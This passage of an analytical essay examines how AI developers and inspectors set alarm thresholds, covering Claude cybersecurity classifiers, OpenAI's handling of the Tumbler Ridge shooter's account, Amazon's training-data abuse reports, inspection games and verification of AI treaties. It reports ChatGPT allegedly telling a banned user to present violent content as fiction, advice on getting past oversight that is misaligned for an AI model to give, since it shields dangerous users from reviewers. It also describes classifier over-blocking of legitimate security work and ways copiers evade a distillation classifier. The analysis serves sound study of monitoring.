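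Fable 5.1, released on September 1, provides better evidence of an improved detector. In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model was more capable. A wider margin follows from the threshold rule when a miss becomes more harmful. But Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Moving the same classifier's threshold can't both widen the margin and reduce false alarms.

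Anthropic again defines false positives by its own intentions, as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", so harmless requests inside the safety margin may not count as false positives.

Press reports of the same release give a figure that depends less on the definition. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. MacRumors (2026) describes the figure as 60% fewer false positives for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These are different quantities, because interventions include correct alarms. Axios doesn't say which version of Fable 5 is the baseline. If it is the July version, part of the improvement only reversed the extra blocking that Anthropic had added to bring the model back.

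The share of sessions that trigger a safeguard can also change when the classifier doesn't. Suppose 4 sessions in 100 trigger a safeguard, and the people behind 2 of those sessions stop using the model. The share then falls to 2 in 98, or about 2%. To separate changes in the classifier from changes in who uses the model, Anthropic would have to run the same harmful and harmless requests through each version and publish the rates of misses and false alarms.

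Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. It also says that Anthropic had recently expanded the verification programs for people who need the other version.

### The people who were blocked

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocking. His business benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic had its own commercial reason to take such complaints seriously, because it was preparing to go public.

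Complaints continued after Fable 5.2. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that could be fixed with one line, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for verification, but he objected to waiting several business days, showing a passport or identity card, and giving up any exemption from data retention. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

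One engineer's experience shows how a false alarm can harm outsiders, because a security flaw that stays open also endangers the product's users. A single case can't show how often this happens, and the engineer doesn't say which Claude model he was using. He argues that criminals use models without safeguards, so blocking him protects nobody. Anthropic made much the same argument against the government in June, when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

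Anthropic could answer that the safety margin is meant to keep attackers from using abilities that weaker models lack, and that this requires blocking some requests near the boundary. This argument is more convincing for a request to write an exploit than for a one-line repair. But an attacker can also claim to own the code, and a classifier with access only to the conversation can't verify this. The engineer could have proved who he was, but switching to another model was quicker.

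## Deciding when to report a user to the authorities

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

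O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. They banned the account but did not refer the case, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

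The detector had therefore worked, and the case had already reached human reviewers. The miss happened at a second threshold, the one for calling the police, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

It makes sense to set a higher threshold for reporting a user than for banning one, because a report may bring armed officers to the user's door, while a ban takes away an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages of review before a report. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured risk criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

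According to O'Leary, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria over the months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Under the earlier criteria, OpenAI apparently expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. If attackers mention each of these half the time, independently, requiring all three would catch one attacker in eight, while requiring any two would catch half. The number of extra false alarms would depend on how often novelists and people who are merely angry mention two of the three.

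O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. The letter doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts that reviewers had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold for referrals should recheck its old cases, because it already has them on file and a person it previously declined to report may still be dangerous.

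OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but it found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, covers an investigation by Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones, who reviewed large parts of both accounts. Follman reports that the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and that ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier conversations and suggested presenting violent content as fiction. OpenAI has not answered his question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

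A detector can miss a banned user's second account even though it caught the first. After a ban, the user also knows that the company is watching, but nobody who could intervene has been told. Someone who returns after a ban is likely to be more careful, so the first alarm may be the best chance to refer them to the authorities.

### Judging a threshold by one miss

Knowing about the eight deaths can bias people toward concluding that the threshold was too high. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rate the same decision, made with the same information, as worse when it turns out badly, an error called outcome bias. A related error, hindsight bias, makes the bad result seem more predictable than it was.

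Judging the threshold would require knowing how many other accounts looked like this one in June 2025 and what their users went on to do. Suppose reviewers had seen 1,000 similar accounts and only this user went on to kill. The best estimate of the risk would be one in 1,000, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Even this interval overstates the case for a referral, because people are interested in these accounts only because one of the users became a killer.

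A party that considers a missed attack 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral should report all 1,000 users if each user's risk of carrying out an attack is one in 180, and none of them if it is one in 40,000. At the best estimate of one in 1,000, it should report them all. But a referral may not stop an attack, because police might visit an angry teenager, find no grounds to act and leave. If a referral would stop only one attack in four, the ratio falls from 2,000 to 500, and at the best estimate the party should report none of the users.

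The attack is still some evidence for a lower threshold. Anyone who thought such conversations never led to violence should change their mind, and ten attacks by users whom reviewers had declined to report would be a strong argument for lowering it.

What the reviewers knew at the time is better evidence about their decision than the outcome is. Vennavally-Rao notes that, according to The Wall Street Journal, some safety staff wanted OpenAI to alert the police after the ban. If so, informed people disagreed with the decision before anyone knew the outcome. But to assess the staff's judgment, we would also have to count the users they wanted to report who never hurt anyone, and news outlets don't cover those cases.

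### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome, so we can't tell how much the looser criteria changed or how many referrals were false alarms. The referrals were extremely valuable if half of those users would have attacked someone, but if only one in 100 would have, OpenAI reported about 198 people who were not going to hurt anyone.

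OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to news stories about two cases. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes one of them. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

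The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom if it is false. Even a trial may not settle whether he would have carried out the plan, because the arrest prevented anyone from finding out. Sending investigators both sides of a conversation would at least help them tell a plan from a story that the chatbot had encouraged.

OpenAI could still publish figures that would make the threshold easier to judge:

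- the number of accounts that reviewers considered for referral
- the share they referred
- the share of referrals in which police found a weapon, a victim or other independent evidence of a threat
- the number of users whom reviewers declined to report and who later committed violence, as far as OpenAI knows

OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report with relevant data every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo finds no commitment to particular measures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already gives half-yearly counts of government requests for data and of the company's child safety reports, but not of referrals to the police.

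Meanwhile, OpenAI is under pressure to report more. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes the complaint, which relies partly on press reports and whistleblowers. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police in June 2025, that company leaders did not act on the warning, and that a call could have prevented the shooting. It wants damages, including the cost of rebuilding, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI maintains that the user's case did not meet its reporting threshold at the time.

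Families and survivors have also sued. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports 30 new suits by witnesses, which the province's premier, David Eby, attributes to OpenAI walking away from mediation. Such lawsuits penalize OpenAI for misses, but a person it wrongly reports is much less likely to sue, because they may never learn why the police came.

### How fines for misses can make reports less useful

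Banks have faced a similar imbalance for decades. US regulators can fine a bank for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how such fines can backfire.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and receives a high or low signal of laundering. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one, not how suspicious the transaction looked. It investigates both reported and unreported transactions, putting more effort into whichever kind is more likely to be laundering. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. Once the bank has examined a transaction, it gains by reporting it when

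probability of laundering × probability that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing a report.

The bank applies the threshold rule with its own costs in place of society's. A higher fine lowers the bank's threshold, and if the fine is high enough, the bank reports even transactions with a low signal.

For example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Examining a transaction costs the bank $10 and filing a report costs $50. When the bank reports only transactions with a high signal, the government investigates hard enough to uncover half the laundering among them. Takáts's equations then give these results for 1,000 transactions.

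| Fine for failing to report | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Laundering cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | Reports high signals only | 108 | 9 | 4.5 |
| $10 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 |

With a $10 million fine, the bank never misses a case, but the government uncovers no more laundering than it would without any reports, because it can't tell which transactions looked suspicious and has to spread its effort evenly over all of them. Society is worse off than with no fine, since the bank still pays for examinations and paperwork that help nobody.

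In this example, the bank reports only high signals if the fine is between about $250,000 and $6.6 million. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then has a reason to investigate harder, which makes the bank more likely to be fined for a miss. If the harm in the example rose by half, the top of that range would drop from $6.6 million to $4.4 million.

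The simplest remedy is to lower the fine. Takáts also proposes a period free of fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report, so that a bank pays part of the cost of its false alarms. In the example, a fee of about $26 would be enough to stop the bank from reporting everything, even with a $10 million fine. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole without removing the incentive.

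#### The evidence from banking

US data fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. The Treasury's financial crime agency complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

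These are national totals over a few years, so they can't show that the extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutors may have turned to other cases after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Research on Italian banks is more detailed, but its findings are mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that regulators inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't. The inspected banks then filed more reports, mainly when regulators took some kind of action after the inspection. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased and misses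 had decreased. They inferred the fall in misses from a model because laundering that banks don't report mostly stays hidden.

Gara and colleagues present their result as evidence against the crying-wolf effect, but it is compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it. The pressure from Italian regulators may have been moderate enough to improve reporting. This suggests that AI companies need to face some penalty for misses to look for dangerous users at all, but that a very large penalty could lead them to overwhelm the police with weak referrals.

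A chatbot company can also avoid part of the problem by including more information in its reports. In the model, a report contains only the fact that the bank filed it, whereas OpenAI can send the conversation and its own estimate of the risk. If the estimates are calibrated, the police can start with the most dangerous cases, so additional weak referrals do less damage. Weak referrals still take time to read and expose harmless people to the police.

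### A million reports about training data

A company that deliberately sets its threshold low can end up sending mostly false reports, as Amazon did with suspected child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies that become aware of such material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to law enforcement. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before training its AI models on them, and reported 1,098,047 as suspected abuse material. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that human reviewers later found 99.60% of these to be false positives. The other 4,376 were real, and Amazon retracted the false reports.

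The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" when comparing files with a database of known abuse material, to avoid missing anything. If Amazon scanned at least two billion files, its false alarm rate was below 0.06%. Nearly every report was still wrong, because real abuse material was so rare.

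Amazon's threshold was reasonable for deciding which files to remove. A company with billions of files loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless ones, and even one real image in the training data could do harm. But Amazon used the same threshold for reporting, where a false alarm takes up the time of people who look for abused children. Reading all the reports at one minute each would take about 18,000 hours. Amazon could have removed every flagged file at once and reported only those its reviewers confirmed. Amazon says it has since added filters that substantially reduce false positives.

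Even a correct report may be useless if it doesn't help anyone find the victim or the offender. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that Amazon's reports about training data contained no information that police could act on. It also names 12 companies that each left out the detail needed to work out where the offense occurred in more than half of their reports. Among them were Amazon's AI division and two chatbot companies, Character Technologies and X.AI. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon's AI division and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

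The volume of reports also misled the public. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* criticizes coverage that treated 485,000 AI-related reports as reports of AI-generated material, when most came from scans of training data. In all of 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, and more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's scans. About 182,000 of the others involved offenders who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. A policymaker who relied on the total would greatly overestimate how often these offenses occur.

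Amazon's scans only partly illustrate Takáts's effect. Amazon filed these reports through a separate account, so NCMEC could distinguish them from the other 20 million it received that year, and NCMEC still escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports. The million false reports probably did the most harm to Amazon's own 4,376 real cases, which were mixed in with them.

A rising number of reports is hard to interpret. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, 69% more. The company may have had more users, detected a larger share of the abuse or lowered its threshold, and the counts include follow-up reports about the same cases.

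### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about violent thoughts, grudges and fantasies that they would never act on. Critics can object that a private company shouldn't read such conversations and decide whom to report to the police. Reporting also harms users who are never reported, because those who fear a police visit may stop asking for help, including some whom a chatbot could have calmed down or directed to a doctor.

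OpenAI replies that it limits what reviewers can see and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Referrals are also rare. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals a quarter is at most about one per million. But this rate leaves out users whose conversations staff read without making a referral, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many there are. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI's description of the process mentions no way to contest a referral.

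Defenders of referrals can also point to therapists. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held in Tarasoff that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. People still go to therapy despite this limit on confidentiality. The comparison supports having some threshold for referrals, but a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions before calling anyone. A reviewer who has only a transcript is more likely to mistake fiction or dark humor for a plan, which is a reason to require stronger evidence.

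The privacy objection combines two complaints. If the main harm comes from scanning and reading conversations, that is an argument for less monitoring, because the company would read just as much with a higher threshold for referrals. If the main harm comes from police visits and the fear of them, that is an argument for a higher threshold, because it should be counted among the harms of a false alarm.

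Fear of being reported can also make a lower threshold less effective at catching attackers. Suppose reviewers refer half of the dangerous users, and a lower threshold would raise this to 60% if nobody changed their behavior. If publicity leads one in five dangerous users to leave or disguise what they write, and reviewers miss all of those, the company will refer only 48%, with more misses as well as more false alarms than before.

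The company can reduce this risk by using milder responses for weaker evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. OpenAI also alerts parents whose account is linked to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. These steps don't replace calling the police when an attack is imminent, and an abusive parent may be the wrong person to alert.

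## Monitoring between rivals

A rival under watch can study the monitor before deciding whether to break the rules, so the base rate of violations is no longer fixed. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Von Stengel (2014) describes an inspector with limited resources who checks whether someone meets legal obligations they have an incentive to violate. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an early version for arms control in 1962, and others have since applied such games to tax audits, pollution and fare evasion.

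### The ticket inspector's game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) solves a version with two players who each have two choices, based on ticket checks in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for traveling without one is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.50. Each cell gives the company's payoff, then the passenger's.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
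|---|---|---|
| Company checks | €1.50, −€3 | €58.50, −€60 |
| Company doesn't check | €3, −€3 | €0, €0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always checks, everyone pays and the checks waste money, but if it never checks, nobody pays and checks become worthwhile. In the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behavior.

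If the company checks a share p of passengers, traveling without a ticket costs €60 × p on average. A ticket costs €3, so the two are equal when p is 5%. Each check costs the company €1.50 and brings in €60 × v on average, where v is the share of passengers who don't pay, so the company breaks even when v is 2.5%.

The rate of checks therefore depends on the passenger's costs, and the rate of evasion depends on the company's. If the fare doubled, the company would check twice as many passengers in equilibrium, and evasion would still be 2.5%. Halving the cost of a check would halve evasion, even though the company would check no more passengers.

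A heavier fine reduces evasion here only because the company keeps the money. If the inspector gets nothing from the punishment, a heavier one just leads to fewer inspections. Similarly, in Kirstein's model of doping tests with imperfect decisions, harsher punishment doesn't make athletes more likely to comply.

Munich's rate of checks roughly matched the prediction, according to Avenhaus. But fines should also have covered the cost of the checks, and in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. The model assumes that checks are unpredictable, so a monitor whose habits a rival can learn will deter less than calculated.

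### When the innocent are accused too

A monitor of an arms agreement can accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating undetected, loses 7 if the monitor catches it, and loses 4 from a false accusation. Without false alarms, cheating doesn't pay as long as

7 × detection rate > 3 × miss rate,

so a detection rate above 30% is enough to deter it.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state can no longer avoid accusation by complying. In the example, the state complies only if

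detection rate > 30% + 0.4 × false alarm rate.

With a false alarm rate of 10%, the monitor has to catch 34% of violations, and with a rate of 25% it has to catch 40%.

The inspector's incentives change too. If the state never cheated, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would do better to stop checking, and then the state would cheat. Avenhaus shows that the state therefore cheats some of the time in equilibrium. His result can be written as

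odds of cheating = (false alarm rate ÷ detection rate) ÷ cost ratio,

where the cost ratio is the inspector's own. If the inspector considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the monitor has a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the state cheats about 2% of the time. As with the fare dodgers, the state's gains and losses don't affect this figure. They determine how often the inspector checks, which is 65% of the time. If the false alarm rate doubled and the detection rate stayed the same, cheating would rise to nearly 4%, and the inspector would have to check 71% of the time.

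### Announcing the false alarm rate

The inspector can do better by committing to check every time and announcing the false alarm rate before the state decides whether to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this inspector leadership. The inspector then chooses the lowest false alarm rate at which the state gains nothing by cheating.

Suppose the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal spread. With a d′ of 1, the inspector in the example should accept a false alarm rate of about 7.5%, which gives a detection rate of 33%. With a d′ of 2, a false alarm rate of 0.6% is enough, and the detection rate is just over 30%. The state complies in both cases, even though the monitor would miss about two-thirds of violations. The false alarm rate the inspector should accept depends on the rival's gains and losses, unlike a Neyman–Pearson cap on false alarms.

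If the policy works, the monitor's precision is zero, because nobody cheats and every alarm is false. An official who judged the monitor by its precision might switch it off, and then cheating would be worthwhile again. The inspector therefore has to keep its promise through a long run of false alarms, which people find difficult, as the experiments on crying wolf showed.

The inspector also has to know how much the other side would gain by cheating. If the state in the example gains 7 instead of 3, a detection rate of 33% no longer deters it, and the monitor has to catch more than half of violations.

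Some diplomats and political scientists object that these models treat a state that has signed a treaty as likely to cheat. Avenhaus replies that to show compliance is stable, an analyst must work out what would happen if the state cheated.

### How nuclear inspectors set both error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It expects the risk of early detection to deter them, but its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The agency sets targets for how much missing material it should be able to detect, how soon, and with what error rates.

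The amount is a "significant quantity", roughly what a state might need to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The deadline reflects how long a state would take to turn the material into weapon components. This would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

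The common targets for the detection rate are 20%, 50% and 90%. Inspectors use them to decide how many containers to check:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is how many containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four. Inspectors need to check 11 containers for a 20% chance of picking at least one of the four, 32 for a 50% chance, and 88 for a 90% chance. The real detection rate is lower if the instruments sometimes miss a container the state has tampered with.

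The agency sets a low false alarm rate, for example 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. This matters most in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, where measurement error means the recorded and measured amounts never match exactly. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing. The table shows how this uncertainty affects a test with a 1% false alarm rate if a state removes 8 kg.

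| Plutonium in the balance | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Sensitivity (d′) | Chance of noticing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4 | 95% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 1 | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 0.1 | 1.3% |

The IAEA would have to accept a false alarm rate of 46% to have even a 50% chance of noticing the loss at the largest plant. An inspector can keep both misses and false alarms rare only if the measurements are precise enough. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and radiation monitors, which can reveal a diversion even when the accounts can't.

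The agency also keeps false alarms from doing much harm. A broken seal doesn't necessarily mean material is missing, so inspectors measure the material before drawing a conclusion. An innocent state then has to accept another visit but doesn't face an accusation.

### The false missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty near Moscow, judged the warning false. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. Physics Today describes the timing as particularly tense, because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean passenger jet three weeks earlier.

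A miss is only as bad as the harm that an alarm would have prevented. An alarm about a nuclear attack couldn't have stopped the incoming missiles. It could have given Soviet leaders time to launch their own missiles before losing some of them, though they would still have had others on submarines. But a false alarm that the leaders believed could have started a nuclear war.

If starting a war by mistake is ten times as bad as losing those minutes, the cost ratio is 0.1, and leaders should not launch unless the probability of a real attack exceeds 91%. Petrov in effect estimated a likelihood ratio. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, while a malfunction could easily show five. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

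Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the two countries came to war.

American systems raised false alarms too. In November 1979, an exercise tape mistakenly used on a US warning computer led American forces to take alert actions. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors. They had good reason to care about the accuracy of a monitor they didn't control, because any response would have been aimed at them. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

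### Verifying agreements on AI

States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't check that rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to verify rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. A state could break such rules by lying about what a known data center does, or by building a hidden one.

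Nuclear inspectors can measure what a treaty bans. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but only the SS-20 was banned, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, contrasts this with AI and argues that there is no similar way to detect a harmful AI outcome before it happens. Most verification proposals would therefore have inspectors look for computing power, which requires chips, buildings and electricity.

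Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They point out that a cheating state will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If the verifier would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centers, the state will hide a data center. The chance of catching it is then about 30%, and better checks on declarations won't raise it.

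Using several independent methods to look for the same violation raises the detection rate. Three methods that each catch half of all hidden data centers would together catch 87.5%. But if one alarm is enough to start an investigation, the risk of a false alarm rises too. If each method has a false alarm rate of 5%, a compliant state would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

#### Finding a hidden data center

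Counting chips helps estimate how large a secret project could be. Manufacturers have made 20.2 million chips, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it is possible to identify the company that owns 15.7 million of them, and probably the owners of many of the rest. About a million chips would remain unaccounted for, which is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The paper describes hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip) as difficult, but doesn't rule it out.

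A state might even put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for a training run of that size, though large runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Such a data center is much easier to detect during construction than once it is running, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables are easy to track.

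A rival could also split the project into small "islands" hidden at industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years, a deadline based on how fast covert computing loses its value. Splitting up is risky because having more islands makes it easier for inspectors to find one. By the IAEA's formula, a 95% chance of finding an island takes 259 inspections if 10 of 1,000 possible sites hide one, but 950 if only one site does.

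#### How much detection is enough

The detection rates in these proposals differ widely. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept, and the target in the grid study is 95%. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a much lower rate can deter cheating. In its model, monitors initially have 12 months to catch a secret advance by the trailing country. Monitoring that produces one finding every 31 months on average would be just enough to deter that country, even though a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time.

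This low figure is adequate only if the aim is deterrence and the rival weighs its gains and losses as the model assumes. To also limit a rival that cheats anyway to a 5% chance of success, monitors would need about one finding every four months, nearly eight times the rate needed for deterrence. If progress in AI shortens the window, they need more findings per month just to maintain deterrence. The burden of monitoring also can't exceed what either country gains from the agreement, so there may be no level of monitoring that deters cheating and that both would accept.

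According to the grid study, the detection goal is largely a political decision and should depend on what a potential cheater expects to gain and lose. At the study's 95% target, a rational state would cheat only if the gain were more than 19 times the penalty. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would raise the required detection rate, as in the earlier example.

#### Fear of cheating and fear of exposure

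A state that mainly fears cheating wants a low threshold, because a missed violation could let its rival gain a decisive lead. But an alarm may bring foreign inspectors into data centers that hold a state's most valuable models or military work, where they could learn secrets even if they find no violation. A state that mainly fears this wants a high threshold. A state with both fears would prefer a low threshold for its rival and a high one for itself.

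The method of verification affects how much harm a false alarm does. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet, but expose more information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections, which would let any state that suspects a violation demand a surprise visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections. They would help catch cheats, but a rival could pretend to suspect a violation in order to spy.

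Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make false alarms less harmful. Secure hardware could test a state's models and release only a pass or a fail, so inspectors would never see the models. A verifier with ambiguous evidence could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. Both kinds of state could more easily accept a low threshold for asking a question than for imposing a penalty. But the secure hardware needs much more work. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a state would have even more reason to try.

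### Does competition make developers tolerate misses?

Developers compete for customers, who notice false alarms much more than misses. If a blocked user switches to a competitor, the developer loses a sale and the competitor gains one, so the developer loses much more than society does.

In the running example, if this doubles the developer's cost of a false alarm, the developer raises its threshold and misses about 0.8 more harmful sessions a day. If a competitor of the same size does the same, neither wins customers from the other, but together they miss about 1.6 more harmful sessions a day.

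There is some evidence of such pressure. Baker and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading AI companies rushed releases, fell short of commitments to invest in safety, and gave safety culture less priority. They also describe lawmakers in the United States and China retreating from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. These reports concern safety in general and don't show that any company raised a monitor's threshold.

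The launch of Fable 5 is evidence against a simple version of the argument, because Anthropic's hurry to release the model led to more false alarms. Anthropic later reduced blocking, which fits the argument better, but improved detectors can explain part of the reduction.

Competitors can also make misses more damaging to a company by reporting them to the government, as Amazon did with the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. But this does little to prevent misses that nobody outside the company would find.

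A better test would measure a developer's miss rate on the same set of attacks before and after a competitor releases a less guarded model. If the miss rate rose but the harm a miss could do had not changed, competition would be a likely explanation.

### Classifiers against copying

Most misuse classifiers protect outsiders, but a classifier against distillation also protects the developer from competitors. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. It argues that copying Fable 5 could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards.

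Copying a model takes a large number of its answers, and each one may look harmless. A copier might ask for worked solutions to thousands of math problems, but a teacher writing a textbook or a researcher testing the model might do the same. False alarms are therefore hard to avoid if the classifier judges requests one at a time.

A single miss also does little harm, because one answer is only a tiny part of what the copier needs. Suppose a copier wants a million answers and the classifier flags 90% of its requests. Anthropic tells users whenever a flagged request goes to the weaker fallback model, so the copier can send ten million requests and discard the flagged answers. The classifier makes copying slower and more conspicuous but doesn't prevent it. Setting a high threshold for single requests and closely watching accounts that send unusually many would probably catch more copiers and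 disturb fewer honest users.

Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This should help against copying, but business customers lose some privacy.

The developer's own interest can justify a much lower threshold than the public interest would. Suppose 1,000 of the million daily sessions in the running example come from copiers. The danger to the public from missing one of these sessions is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the developer's loss of business is as bad as another 900.

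| Who counts the costs | Cost ratio | Threshold | False alarms a day | Copying sessions caught |
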